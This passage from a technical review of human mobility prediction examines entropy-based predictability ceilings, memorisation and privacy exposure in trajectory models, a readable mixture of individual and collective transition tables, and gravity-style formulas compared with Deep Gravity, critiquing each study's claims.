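When a person's movements are repetitive, only a long sequence of places is likely to be one that hasn't appeared before, so the average length of the shortest new sequence is large and the entropy is low. The resulting upper limit on predictive accuracy therefore largely measures how much the person's movements repeat.

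Much of the 93% reflects people staying where they are. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard calculated a ceiling on predictability of about 71% for Danish students when considering movement alone. This ceiling hardly depended on how far a student travelled, but it was lower for students who divided their time among more places and slightly lower for extroverts.

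Later researchers who used the entropy method on other data obtained ceilings between 43% and 95%, according to Smolak and colleagues. In their own data, every algorithm they tried exceeded the supposed ceiling for some people, including the rule of always guessing the most frequent place. One reason is that the method assumes a person's habits stay the same throughout, which was not true of the Copenhagen student who moved house in week 20. Another is that researchers calculate the ceiling from the whole sequence but score predictions only on the last part.

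The 2026 method by Xu and colleagues estimates the lowest achievable error directly. It turns each recent history into a list of numbers, finds other histories with similar numbers and checks how often the same place came next. If six of ten nearly identical histories were followed by a trip home and the rest by trips elsewhere, a model with only that information could be right about 60% of the time.

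To check their estimates without knowing the true ceiling, Xu and colleagues replaced a share ρ of the true next places with random ones. For *C* possible places and a best known accuracy *a*, a sensible estimate should lie between

(1 − ρ) × *a* + ρ/*C* and 1 − ρ × (1 − 1/*C*)

For the New York data, *C* is 497 and *a* is 61.3%. If half the next places are random, the ceiling should be between 31% and 50%. On the two Foursquare cities, the older entropy estimate was on average about 44 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the best of three prediction models. The closest new estimate was within about one point on average.

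An estimate's close agreement with working models is reassuring only if those models are good. The best of the three predicted the right New York place 38% of the time on the original data, well below the 61.3% that Xu and colleagues take as the best known accuracy. An estimate that closely follows their own models may therefore be too low, while the entropy estimate is probably too high.

None of these ceilings is for unfamiliar trips alone, so we can't use them to work out how much of the drop in accuracy at low overlap was avoidable. Luca and colleagues showed that some of it was, by reranking the networks' predictions with known laws of movement, which raised accuracy on such trips. Bontorin and colleagues address the same problem using other people's movements, as the next section describes. The networks had missed patterns that could have improved their predictions, but that is not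 the same as having memorised trajectories.

### What trained models retain about individuals

Memorisation is easier to detect by examining how a trained model behaves on data from the people it was trained on. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (*Secrets Everywhere*, 2026) did this with phone records from Shanghai and Shenzhen and app-based location data from a Japanese city. They divided each three-day trajectory into half-hour steps and trained each model on 2,000 trajectories.

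They adapted a measure called exposure from research on language models. Researchers originally planted a random number in the training text and checked whether the trained model assigned it a higher probability than other random numbers. Because the planted number doesn't help with ordinary prediction, a much higher probability reveals memorisation. In mobility data, however, the private information is useful for prediction, since a model needs the location of the student's home to predict the trip there. Any competent model would also assign random trajectories a low probability.

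Kouam and colleagues therefore compared each training trajectory with realistic alternatives. In their main test, they described trajectories only by the distance and direction moved at each step, and grouped those with similar movements. They trained on one trajectory from the centre of each group and kept the others as references. For a student who travels 5 kilometres north each morning and returns at night, the references would be people who make similar journeys elsewhere in the city. The researchers reasoned that a model which had learned only how people commute should find all of these about equally likely. Exposure is

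log₂(number of references) − log₂(rank of the real trajectory)

If there are 128 references and the real trajectory ranks 8th, exposure is 7 − 3 = 4. A second measure, preference, is the rank divided by the number of references, which is 0.06 here. A third, magnitude, is the difference between the real trajectory's log-probability score and the average score of its references.

If a model did not favour its training data, the median exposure would be about 1, and about 10% of the trajectories would rank in the top tenth. The results below are for a simple LSTM, a recurrent network with gates.

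| Data | Median exposure | Trajectories ranked in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 1.79 | 21.8% |
| Shenzhen | 4.19 | 67% |
| Japanese city | 5.64 | 88.9% |

The network's error on validation data was still falling when training ended, so this is not ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data while getting worse on new data.

These results are more direct evidence than the overlap curves, but the references pass through different places from the real trajectory, which weakens the comparison. The Japanese data cover 30,785 places, and 2,000 people's trajectories may leave out many of them. A network would give a low probability to a trajectory through streets missing from its training data, even if it had retained nothing about any particular person. A stricter test would train the network twice, with and without one person's trajectory, and compare the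 probability it gives that trajectory each time.

Another of their tests partly avoids the problem by replacing four hours of a trajectory with alternatives built from the same person's places. The alternatives were the same hours on another day, the same stops in a different order, or one place repeated throughout. In Shenzhen, the simple LSTM showed much less sign of memorisation on this test, and usually ranked the real version in the lower half. The test probably understates memorisation, because people often stay put from one half-hour to the next, so a model tends to give a repeated place a high probability. Together, the tests suggest that networks retain where people go more than the exact order of their visits.

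### Who bears the privacy cost

Within each dataset, the network memorised people with regular lives most. In Shenzhen, Kouam and colleagues classed 9.5% of trajectories as highly routine, and nearly all of these ranked in the top tenth against their references. Trajectories with more exploration were less exposed. People who stayed in one place for long periods or kept returning to the same places were the most exposed, while the distance they covered had no consistent effect. Across datasets, however, exposure was highest in the Japanese data, where movement was most varied. The researchers suggest that a network which finds few shared patterns memorises individual trajectories instead.

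Depth does not explain how much a model memorises. These are the Shenzhen results for five of the models, with a second-order Markov chain, which uses the two most recent locations.

| Model | Correct first guesses | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMove, with attention to the previous two days | 92.7% | 2.49 |
| Markov chain | 91.3% | 2.82 |
| Simple LSTM | 89.7% | 4.31 |
| LSTPM | 86.5% | 2.31 |
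| Graph-Flashback, a small graph-based network | 32.0% | 5.07 |

The accuracies are high partly because people often stay where they are for the next half-hour. The most accurate model had one of the lowest exposures and the least accurate had the highest, so a network doesn't need to memorise more to predict better. Kouam and colleagues also report that memorisation harms accuracy, because the trajectories with the highest magnitude are those whose references the model predicts worst. But their definition of magnitude may produce much of this correlation, since a model that gives the references low probabilities will tend to have both a high magnitude and a low accuracy on them.

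Memorisation is a privacy risk because someone who can query the model might recover where a person went. Kouam and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that, given a commuter's workplace, suggests the places that person usually visits after work, which might include a medical clinic. They simulated an attacker who knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and uses the model's predictions to search for the rest. In Shanghai, the attacker needed fewer attempts for trajectories with a higher magnitude, but this relationship was weaker in the other datasets. When the attacker knew only a person's home and tried to find the workplace, memorisation made a visible difference in Shanghai but very little elsewhere. The paper's conclusion that memorised patterns are "easy to extract" is stronger than these results support.

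Because the risk varies so much between people, the researchers propose giving the most exposed users more protection, for instance by adding more noise to their data during training. Replacing the network with a readable model would not remove the risk. The Markov chain's exposure was in the middle of the range, and anyone who obtained its transition table could read the recorded movements directly.

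## Can a transparent model predict departures from routine?

When someone leaves a place for the first time, their own record contains no earlier trips from there. Other people have usually left the same place before, and their trips may be a good guide to where this person will go. In 2025 Bontorin and colleagues used this idea to build a model from two tables of frequencies and a rule for combining them, so anyone can check a forecast by hand. They report that it is better than a deep network at predicting out-of-routine trips, which overlap little with what the person did in the training data.

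### Combining two tables

The individual table, I, is one person's transition table, like the invented student's. The collective table, C, is built the same way from everybody's trips, so its row for the lecture hall covers all recorded departures from there.

The weight on each table depends on how scattered the person's own departures from the current place have been. The researchers measure this by the entropy of the row in I, divided by its largest possible value:

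S = −Σ I(*k*) × log I(*k*) / log *L*

The sum runs over the destinations *k*, and *L* is the number of different places the person has visited. (S here is not the count of places in the exploration formula.) If the person always goes to the same destination, S is 0. If the person goes equally often to every place they know, S is 1. The forecast is then

M = (1 − S) × I + S × C

Suppose that by the end of term the student has visited ten places, and leaves the lecture hall for home 80% of the time and for the gym and the café 10% of the time each. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64. Dividing by ln 10, which is 2.30, gives an S of 0.28, so 72% of the forecast comes from the student's own table. If the student instead went to all three equally often, the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10, and S would be 0.48, so nearly half the forecast would come from other people.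 The forecasts below use invented figures for the collective table.

| Destination | Everybody's departures | Forecast if the student mostly goes home | Forecast if the student goes to all three equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 2% | 58% | 18% |
| Gym | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Café | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Railway station | 30% | 8% | 14% |

The student has never gone from the lecture hall to the station, so the individual table gives the station a probability of zero. The mixture ranks it fourth in both cases, which counts as correct under ACC@5. This probably explains some of the model's advantage on that measure, because when a person has only three known destinations, the individual table leaves two of the five guesses unused and the collective table fills them.

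If the person has never left the current place before, the row in I is empty. The researchers then set S to 1, so the forecast comes entirely from C. A single departure reverses this. If the student has left the airport once, for home, the row is 100% home and S is 0, so other people's trips from the airport have no effect on the forecast, even though one trip is weak evidence. This happens because S measures how scattered the departures are but not how many there have been.

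Finally, the researchers pass M through the softmax function to obtain probabilities. This step is unnecessary, because the entries of M already add up to 1, and the softmax makes the probabilities almost equal. In a city with 1,000 areas, the 58% for home would fall to about 0.2%. The ranking of places stays the same, so ACC@5 doesn't change, but the model's negative log-likelihood would be very poor.

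An earlier IBM research report, *Predicting Personal Mobility with Individual and Group Travel Histories*, similarly combined individual and collective behaviour with features of the region such as land use. *Breaking the habit* (McInerney, Stein and colleagues, 2013) introduced a measure, instantaneous entropy, to identify temporary departures from routine, and a statistical model that represents them explicitly. In the mixture by Bontorin and colleagues, by contrast, the weight depends only on the place the person is leaving, so the student would get the same forecast on an ordinary Tuesday and on the day of a rail strike. The model can therefore allow for departures from routine in general, but it can't predict when one will happen.

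### Results in five cities

The company Cuebiq supplied GPS records from about two million phone users who had agreed to share them. The main test covers New York, Boston, Seattle, Phoenix and New Orleans from 3 January to 1 March 2020. Bontorin and colleagues divided each city into rectangles of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres, so the task is to predict a neighbourhood rather than a building. They kept only days with at least four stops.

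They measured overlap by the longest common subtrajectory, but compared each test day only with the same person's earlier days, whereas Luca and colleagues searched everyone's. These ACC@5 scores are unweighted averages over the five cities.

| Overlap with the person's own past | Individual table | Collective table | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5.6% | 41.6% | 35.7% |
| 20–40% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 48.9% |
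| 40–60% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 68.3% |
| 60–80% | 85.1% | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| 80–100% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 92.3% |
| All trajectories | 60.2% | 56.7% | 68.5% |

The mixture has the best overall score in every city. It gains most between 20% and 60% overlap, where it beats the better of the two tables by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the city and the bin.

On the least familiar days, however, the collective table alone beats the mixture in all five cities (in New York, by 39.9% to 35.0%). Adding the person's own history therefore makes the forecast worse on these days, perhaps partly because the model gives too much weight to places the person has left only once or twice. On the most familiar days, the individual table alone beats the mixture by 3 to 8 points, although the paper's text gives the gap as around 1%. A forecaster could not choose the better table in advance, because a day's overlap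 is known only once the day is over.

The individual table's 5.6% is not very surprising, because a day has low overlap when few of its stops match the person's record, and the table only summarises that record. The collective table's 41.6% is more informative, and it doesn't depend on the easiest cases, because the researchers left out days with no overlap. In a 2024 preprint covering three of the cities, Bontorin and colleagues report that 64% of the moves on those days stayed within one rectangle. The collective table scored between 66% and 77% on those days, so including them would have raised its average.

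The collective table does benefit from larger areas, though. When the researchers repeated the New York test with squares 153 metres wide, its score in the lowest bin fell from 42% to 22%, level with the mixture's. Correct forecasts of unfamiliar trips often identify only the neighbourhood.

The collective table also works much better from some places than from others, and examining its rows helps to explain why. The researchers compared the entropy of each row of C with the accuracy of forecasts from that place, for days with up to 40% overlap. In Boston the correlation was about −0.85, so forecasts were best from places where most people go to the same few destinations. The correlation was weaker in Seattle (−0.66) and New York (−0.5). The places with accurate forecasts cluster around city centres and, in Boston, around Logan airport.

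Trips that start near Boston's busiest area also tend to be short. A 10-kilometre trip is about 28 times rarer than a 1-kilometre trip there, compared with about 8 times elsewhere. The pattern persisted when the researchers cut the number of training trips from busy places, so having more data on the centre does not fully explain it. A planner can calculate these entropies before forecasting to find where the collective table is likely to be unreliable.

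### The pandemic test

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many people's routines at once. Bontorin and colleagues fitted the three models to data from before the World Health Organization declared the pandemic on 11 March 2020, then tested them on the following five months without refitting. These are the averages over the five cities.

| Model | ACC@5, March to April | ACC@5, July to August | Average relative fall |
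|---|---|---|---|
| Individual table | 43.0% | 24.1% | 44% |
| Collective table | 58.2% | 54.3% | 7% |
| Mixture | 66.1% | 58.4% | 12% |

The mixture was the most accurate model in every city in every month, but its lead over the collective table halved, from about 8 points to 4. It was also less robust than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the falls in accuracy as 44.16%, 4.51% and 5.32%, the last for the mixture. These figures probably describe the original three cities, since they also appear in the 2024 preprint. For those cities, the published scores imply falls of about 44%, 5% and 10%. The text's figure for the mixture is about half what it should be, whether or not it describes only those cities.

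The pandemic's share of the decline is harder to determine, because individual tables also go out of date in ordinary years as people change jobs and move house. The individual table kept losing accuracy through July and August, well after the strictest spring lockdowns, which is consistent with ageing data. Repeating the test on 2019 data with the same delay would separate the two effects. A city could refit the tables every month, which would make the individual table more useful than it was in this test.

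The collective table may also have looked more robust because people stayed close to home. Before the pandemic, it had predicted moves within a rectangle well. The researchers didn't split the pandemic results by overlap or by whether a person stayed in the same rectangle.

*Artificial and collective intelligence for the most accurate prediction of human movements* (2025), an announcement from FBK, the Italian research institute where most of the team works, quotes Massimiliano Luca as saying that traditional models fall short during events such as the pandemic. The pandemic test supports this for a model that is a table of one person's habits. The test did not include a deep network, and one trained on everybody's trips might have lost much less accuracy.

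### Readable, but hardly mechanistic

Bontorin and colleagues present their model as a contribution to the debate between mechanistic models and deep learning. The model is interpretable because a reader can trace any forecast to two rows of frequencies and one weight. It is mechanistic only if it also describes a process that produces the behaviour.

People who are unsure where to go may follow the crowd, and the paper cites research on social influence to support this explanation, but the collective table can't confirm it because it records only where people went. If 30% of people leave the lecture hall for the station, they may be copying each other, or each may have a train to catch, and the table would be the same. S doesn't measure how unsure a person is either. A student who alternates between home and the gym on a fixed timetable knows where to go next, yet has a high S. The weight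 describes the uncertainty of someone who sees only the transition table.

Like the exploration and preferential return model, the mixture combines a person's known places with other destinations, but it has no parameters like ρ and γ that describe how people behave. It can't predict trips to or from the planned metro station either, because nobody has made one yet. It is better described as a transparent statistical model than as a mechanistic one.

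### Was the network a strong enough rival?

In relative terms, the recurrent network's overall ACC@5 was 2% lower than the mixture's in Seattle and 4% lower in the other four cities. The difference is small enough that the team's own accounts differ on which model did better. In the text of their 2024 preprint, Bontorin and colleagues report that the network was 1% to 2% ahead, but in the supplement's detailed results the mixture was ahead in all three cities.

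The supplement also gives the network's score in each overlap bin. These are averages over New York, Boston and Seattle.

| Overlap | Individual table | Mixture | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.7% | 37.4% | 15.7% |
| 20–40% | 31.8% | 47.4% | 34.6% |
| 40–60% | 58.6% | 65.4% | 62.0% |
| 60–80% | 81.3% | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| 80–100% | 97.1% | 93.2% | 97.6% |

The mixture predicts unfamiliar days much better than the network does, though the network is better on familiar ones. With the smaller squares, the network's lead at 60–80% overlap shrinks from 10 points to less than 1. The network also beats the individual table in every row, so it learned something beyond each person's own transition frequencies.

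But the mixture was compared with an Elman network, a plain recurrent design with no gates or attention. In the 2022 tests by Luca and colleagues, the attention-based STAN had a higher overall ACC@5 than a plain recurrent network on all five datasets, by 10% to 75%. The mixture's lead of 2% to 4% over the Elman network therefore doesn't justify the claim that it surpasses "even advanced deep learning methods". STAN might still have done badly on the least familiar days in the American data, but nobody can tell from this experiment.

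Other networks explicitly use the kind of information in the collective table. Graph-Flashback, for example, builds a graph of observed transitions between places and feeds the result into a recurrent network. *Beyond Regularity* (2025) describes it among the existing models for next-location prediction. It would have been a more demanding comparison, because it could have shown whether a network still fails on unfamiliar trips when it has access to other people's transitions.

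### Transparency or other people's trips?

The results suggest that the gain comes from what information the models use and how directly they use it, rather than from transparency. The individual and collective tables are equally easy to read, but on the least familiar days the individual table scores 5.6% and the collective table scores 41.6%. The opaque network scores between them.

An earlier remedy by Luca and colleagues supports this view, because it improved networks on unfamiliar trips without making them readable. It reranks a network's predictions using three regularities in human movement:

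- People prefer short trips. The reranker receives the average distance between the person's consecutive stops.
- Visits to a place become rarer with both distance and frequency of visits. The reranker receives the five most probable places according to a formula proportional to 1/(*r* × *f*)^1.6, where *r* is distance and *f* is the number of visits anyone has made to the place.
- Some people mostly return to a few places and others keep exploring. The reranker receives a label for the person's type.

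A second neural network combines these inputs with the original network's score for each place. Luca and colleagues trained it on examples that each contained the correct next place and 20 randomly chosen wrong ones.

They report a relative improvement of up to 96% on trips with little overlap. That figure comes from the plain recurrent network on the New York Foursquare data, where ACC@5 rose from 2.6% to 5.1% in the bin with the lowest Jaccard similarity. A Markov chain already scored 4.5% in that bin. The other four networks gained about as much, between 2.5 and 3.3 points, but their relative gains are smaller because they started higher. In the corresponding bin, the networks gained 3 to 7 points on Gowalla and less than 1 point on the Porto taxis.

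The reranker therefore helps modestly. Its gain is evidence that the original networks had failed to learn some simple facts about how people move. It is not evidence for transparent models, because the reranker passes regularities that a reader can understand through an opaque network.

*Beyond Long-Tail POIs* (Lyu, Lau, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment by giving a network explicit evidence about transitions between points of interest (POIs), such as shops and stations. It begins with a case that an existing network got wrong. Someone in New York went from a coffee shop to a bus station, but the network predicted a bakery. The station was one of the most visited places in the data, but nobody in the training data had gone there directly from that coffee shop. Between 65% and 82% of the distinct transitions in the paper's three test sets appeared at most once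 in training.

Their model, RECAP, starts with a small two-layer transformer that reads the last ten check-ins. One addition summarises where other people's transitions lead in two steps. If people go from the coffee shop to an office and from the office to the station, the station becomes a plausible next stop after the coffee shop, even if nobody went there directly.

The other addition scores each place that the person has already visited. It uses six statistics, including the place's share of the person's visits, its distance, the hours since the last visit and how often the person has gone there from the current place. A small network converts these into π, the probability of returning to each place, and RECAP raises the place's score by

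λ × log(1 + *K* × π)

where *K* is the number of places the person knows and λ sets the weight of this evidence. For someone with ten known places, a place with a π of 0.4 gains λ × log 5, while a place with an average π of 0.1 gains λ × log 2. With the value of λ used for New York, 12, this multiplies the odds of the first place relative to the second by about 60,000. The statistics can thus easily override the transformer.

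Lyu and colleagues compared RECAP with 17 other models on check-ins from New York, Tokyo and a sparser dataset called CA. The table gives the share of correct first guesses, a stricter measure than ACC@5.

| Model | New York | Tokyo | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer alone | 20.9% | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| With other people's transitions | 22.1% | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| With the person's own history as well (RECAP) | 28.4% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
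| RECAP with a linear formula for the six statistics | 25.9% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| Best of the 17 rivals | 23.0% | 24.9% | 16.0% |

RECAP outperformed models that use much more memory. Three of the competing models relied on large language models and needed 25 to 53 gigabytes of graphics memory, while RECAP needed about 1 gigabyte or less. A few well-chosen statistics were more useful than a longer sequence. K1-POI, which was most often the best of the competing models, uses only the latest check-in, and it became less accurate when the researchers gave it the person's full history to encode.

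RECAP also predicted rare transitions better than competing models did. These transitions are the closest to departures from routine, so networks do not inevitably fail on unfamiliar trips. For transitions that appeared at most once in training, the 20 places RECAP ranked most likely included the true one 71% of the time in New York, against 60% for the best competing model.

Most of RECAP's improvement, however, comes from the person's own history, while in the American cities other people's trips mattered most on the least familiar days. The two studies probably deal with different kinds of departure. In the New York validation data, 72% of rare transitions ended at a place the person had already visited, and only the combination of start and destination was new. The individual table can't use those earlier visits because it records only where the person went next from the current place.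 The mixture can't use them either if the student has never left the airport before. Its forecast then comes entirely from other people's trips, although the student's home is an obvious guess. Adding each person's overall visit frequencies to the mixture would be easy and would keep it readable.

Journeys to places that are new to the person remain very hard to predict. Before the researchers added the person's history, the 20 most likely places included the true one for 2% of such trips in New York, 14% in Tokyo and 21% on CA. Adding the history makes these trips even harder to predict, because it moves familiar places up the list. On CA, with the value of λ that gives the most accurate first guesses, the model's top 20 guesses include the true place for only 7% of trips to new places. Reducing λ to 1 raises this to 20%, but lowers the share of correct first guesses overall from 19.6% to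 17.5%. Models tuned for average accuracy will tend to favour routine in this way, whether or not they are transparent.

The linear version of RECAP shows that a partly readable model can still predict well. It scores each known place with a weighted sum of six meaningful quantities, yet it beats the best rival in New York and on CA and nearly matches it in Tokyo. The full scorer does better partly because return visits peak about a day after the last one and then become less likely, and a straight line can't represent a peak. A curve with an explicit peak might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the transformer underneath would still be opaque. RECAP and the mixture of tables can't be compared directly because the two studies used different data.

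The mixture is also limited in practice because its collective table needs location records from a large number of people, which many regions don't have. Bontorin and colleagues suggest filling the table with the output of models that estimate travel between areas from population and distance alone.

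## Can a short formula predict travel flows as well as a deep network?

The usual way to estimate travel between areas from population and distance alone is the gravity model, which George Zipf proposed in 1946 by analogy with Newton's law of gravitation. It doesn't predict where any individual will go. It predicts a flow, the number of trips from one place to another in a given period:

T = *C* × *m*ₒ × *m*_d / *d*^α

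*m*ₒ and *m*_d are the populations of the origin and the destination, and *d* is the distance between them. Researchers fit *C* and α to data. If α is 2 and *C* is 0.0001, the model predicts 0.0001 × 10,000,000,000 / 2,500, or 400 trips a week, between two towns of 100,000 people each that are 50 kilometres apart. At 100 kilometres it predicts 100. Researchers also apply the formula to migration and trade, according to *The gravity model for social systems* (2025).

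A common version takes the number of people leaving each origin as known and predicts only how they divide among the destinations. For each origin, it therefore produces something like a row of the collective table, without using anyone's location records.

### Deep Gravity

In *A Deep Gravity model for mobility flows generation*, Simini, Barlacchi and colleagues (2021) point out that this version is equivalent to a single-layer neural network. The layer scores each destination with a weighted sum of the logarithms of its population and distance, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares. Their model, Deep Gravity, has 15 hidden layers and 39 inputs. The inputs are the distance, the populations of the origin and destination, and 18 other features of each place, such as land use, road length and the number of restaurants, schools and shops.

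Suppose 1,000 people leave a town, and the network scores three destinations 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, so the predicted flows are 665, 245 and 90 people.

The usual measure of accuracy for flows is the common part of commuters (CPC):

CPC = 2 × (sum of the smaller of each predicted and true flow) / (sum of predicted flows + sum of true flows)

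If the true flows were 600, 300 and 100, the overlap would be 600 + 245 + 90 = 935, and the CPC would be 2 × 935 / 2,000 = 0.935, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

Simini and colleagues divided England, Italy and New York State into squares 25 kilometres wide, trained models on half of the squares and predicted flows between small census areas within the others. They also tested two intermediate models to find out where any improvement came from.

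| Model | England | Italy | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gravity | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Deep network with only population and distance | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Single layer with all 39 inputs | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Deep Gravity | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The largest reported gain, 1,076%, was for the most populous tenth of the New York squares, where CPC rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Within England, the scores hardly changed when the researchers left one of nine major cities out of training and tested the model on it.

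In England the extra inputs contributed most of the improvement. In New York they added only 0.02 to the score of a deep network that used population and distance alone. The plain gravity model had the right inputs there but combined them badly, so a better formula with the same inputs might do nearly as well as the network.

### Searching for a formula

In *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models*, Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues (2025) looked for such a formula with the Bayesian machine scientist. This program performs symbolic regression, searching for the form of an equation as well as its parameters.

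It starts from one formula and repeatedly proposes a small change. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022) gives examples. From θ × *x*₁, the program might change the operation to get θ + *x*₁, add a term to get θ × *x*₁ + *x*₂, or replace a block to get θ × exp(*x*₂). It then fits the new formula's parameters and calculates a description length:

L = *B*/2 − ln *p*(*M*)

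*B* is the Bayesian information criterion, which rises with the formula's error and with its number of parameters. The prior probability *p*(*M*) is higher for formulas built from operations that are common in science. The program's designers took the frequencies of these operations from 4,080 formulas on Wikipedia (*Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System*, 2023). This prior does not favour formulas that resemble the law of gravity.

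The program always accepts a change that shortens the description. It accepts a change that lengthens the description by Δ with probability *e*^(−Δ), so it accepts one that adds 2 about 14% of the time. Because it sometimes accepts longer descriptions, it can move on from a mediocre formula, and it collects many good formulas instead of one.

Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues gave the program 1,000 weekly flows between towns in each of six US states, taken from 2019 phone data. The formula had to be the same in every state, but its parameters could differ. Each extra parameter adds half of ln 1,000 to L in each state, or about 21 in total. A parameter that reduces the squared error by 0.7% in every state offsets that, so the penalty for length is mild.

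### Reading one of the formulas

The formula below is the one whose predictions came closest to the median of all the formulas collected.

T = *A* × [1 + *B* × (*m*ₒ*m*_d + *C m*_d + *D*) / *d*^α]^γ

Here *B* is a fitted parameter, not the information criterion. For New York State, *A* is 87, *B* is 0.000000289, *C* is 10,200, *D* is 103 million, α is 1.72 and γ is 0.97.

- The product *m*ₒ*m*_d divided by *d*^α is the plain gravity model. Doubling the distance divides it by 3.3.
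- The term *C m*_d has the same effect as adding 10,200 residents to the origin. It makes the predicted flow from a village to a city larger than the flow back.
- *D* matters only for trips between small places.
- The exponent γ is close to 1 in New York, so it changes little there.
- The 1 and *A* together set a minimum. However small or distant the towns are, the formula predicts at least 87 trips a week.

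For the two towns of 100,000 people, the fraction is 3.85 and the formula predicts 402 trips. At 500 kilometres it predicts 93 trips, while the plain gravity model in the earlier example predicts 4.

In a plain-language account, *Machine-discovered laws of human mobility*, the researchers write that gravity models "needed only a few tweaks". The most important tweak is probably the minimum flow, because plain gravity models severely underestimate small flows and sometimes predict less than one traveller.

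But the 2023 preprint by Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues included only pairs of towns with recorded trips between them. In New York State, that meant 22,492 flows among 498 municipalities, or about 9% of the possible pairs. The formula would still predict at least 87 trips a week for every other pair. It can estimate the size of a flow that is known to exist, but not whether one exists. Anyone who reads the formula can see this limitation, which would be much harder to notice in a network.

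### Six states and four measures

Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues tested the formulas on flows between towns that they had left out of training. The formulas used three inputs: two populations and a distance. Their main competitors, Deep Gravity and a random forest, used 39. The researchers calculated CPC and the median of three other errors:

- **Absolute error** is the difference between the predicted and true number of trips.
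- **Relative error** is that difference divided by the true number.
- **Log-ratio error** is the size of ln(predicted / true). It is 0.69 whether the prediction is double the true flow or half of it.

The table counts the states in which each type of model did best, using the detailed scores in the preprint.

| Measure | A formula from the search | Random forest | Deep Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
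| CPC | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute error | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Relative error | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Log-ratio error | 4 | 2 | 0 |

(The preprint's text credits Deep Gravity with only one state on CPC, but the scores put it first in both California and Florida.)

Some of these wins are tiny. In New York, the best formula had a log-ratio error of 0.607, compared with 0.608 for the random forest. The published article instead counts wins only for the formula with the shortest description, which beat Deep Gravity in 21 of 24 comparisons and the random forest in 13 of 24. On average, its accuracy was indistinguishable from the random forest's. The preprint described the formulas as more accurate overall than machine learning, but the published article describes them as equally accurate, which fits the scores better.

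The researchers had adapted Deep Gravity from small areas to whole towns, which may have put it at a disadvantage, so they also compared the models on Deep Gravity's original task in New York State. The formulas did best there on all four measures. But New York is where Deep Gravity's extra inputs had improved accuracy least in 2021. England, where those inputs had helped most, would be a harder test for a formula with three inputs.

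For travel between towns, the extra inputs seem to add little information beyond population, since towns with more people also have more restaurants and roads. Given all 39 inputs, the machine scientist found a formula that used a few of them, including the number of places to eat at the destination, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Why the measure changes the winner

California is the clearest example of how much depends on the measure.

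| Model | New York: CPC | New York: log-ratio error | California: CPC | California: log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gravity | 0.545 | 0.94 | 0.538 | 0.99 |
| Formula with the shortest description | 0.551 | 0.61 | 0.026 | 0.55 |
| Random forest | 0.547 | 0.61 | 0.401 | 0.59 |
| Deep Gravity | 0.528 | 1.01 | 0.567 | 1.41 |

In California the formula has the lowest log-ratio error, with a typical prediction off by a factor of 1.7, compared with 4.1 for Deep Gravity. But it also has by far the lowest CPC, which the preprint attributes to a few extremely large flows that the formula overestimates. The main text of the published article doesn't mention this failure.

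The formula printed above scored 0.0 on CPC in California because it predicts far too many trips to a very large city. Its exponent γ for California is 2.02, so large flows grow with roughly the square of the product of the populations. The largest Californian town in the training data had 1 million people, but the test data included a city of 3.9 million. The formula predicts about 13 million trips a week to that city from a town of 100,000 people 10 kilometres away, while the largest true flow in the test data was 416,696. Deep Gravity, as Simini and colleagues designed it, can't overpredict in this way because it divides a known number of departures among the destinations.

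An invented example shows how the measures can disagree so completely. A region has one flow of 10,000 trips and nine flows of 100. One model predicts the large flow correctly but predicts a single trip for each small flow. Its CPC is 0.96, but its median log-ratio error is 4.6, which corresponds to a hundredfold underestimate. Another model predicts the nine small flows correctly but predicts a million trips for the large one. Its CPC is 0.02, but its median log-ratio error is 0.

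CPC gives every trip equal weight, so the largest flows dominate it, whereas the median gives every pair of towns equal weight and is unaffected by how bad the worst errors are. An engineer deciding how wide to build a motorway needs accurate predictions of large flows, while an epidemiologist may care more about which small towns an infection will reach. Relative error also favours models that underestimate, since a prediction of zero has an error of only 1 while a prediction of three times the true flow has an error of 2.

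The models' training also favours different measures. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues fitted the formulas to the logarithms of the flows, which is close to minimising log-ratio error. Deep Gravity is trained to give high probabilities to the destinations most people choose, which is closer to maximising CPC.

### What many good formulas explain

The search produced hundreds of formulas that performed well, and the researchers sorted 105 of them by hand. In 17%, every term resembled a gravity model, with a product of populations divided by a function that grows with distance. Another 70% combined such terms with others, and 13% had none. As with any large Rashomon set, having so many accurate formulas makes it easier to find a readable one but harder to believe that a particular one is true.

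In the formula with the shortest description, for example, the logarithm of the flow depends on a power of population and distance, whereas in the formula printed above the flow itself does. With New York's parameters, it predicts 353 trips a week between the two towns of 100,000 people, close to the 402 predicted by the formula above. For trips from one of those towns to a city of 8.8 million people 20 kilometres away, it predicts about 360,000 a week, and the formula above predicts about 110,000. The two formulas have similar average accuracy, which gives a planner little basis for choosing between them.

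The evidence is better for the pattern most of the formulas share, that flows rise with the product of the populations and fall with distance. This pattern is a regularity rather than a mechanism. Pappalardo and colleagues class the gravity model as mechanistic, but Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues call such models phenomenological because the models lack a precise theory of why people travel.

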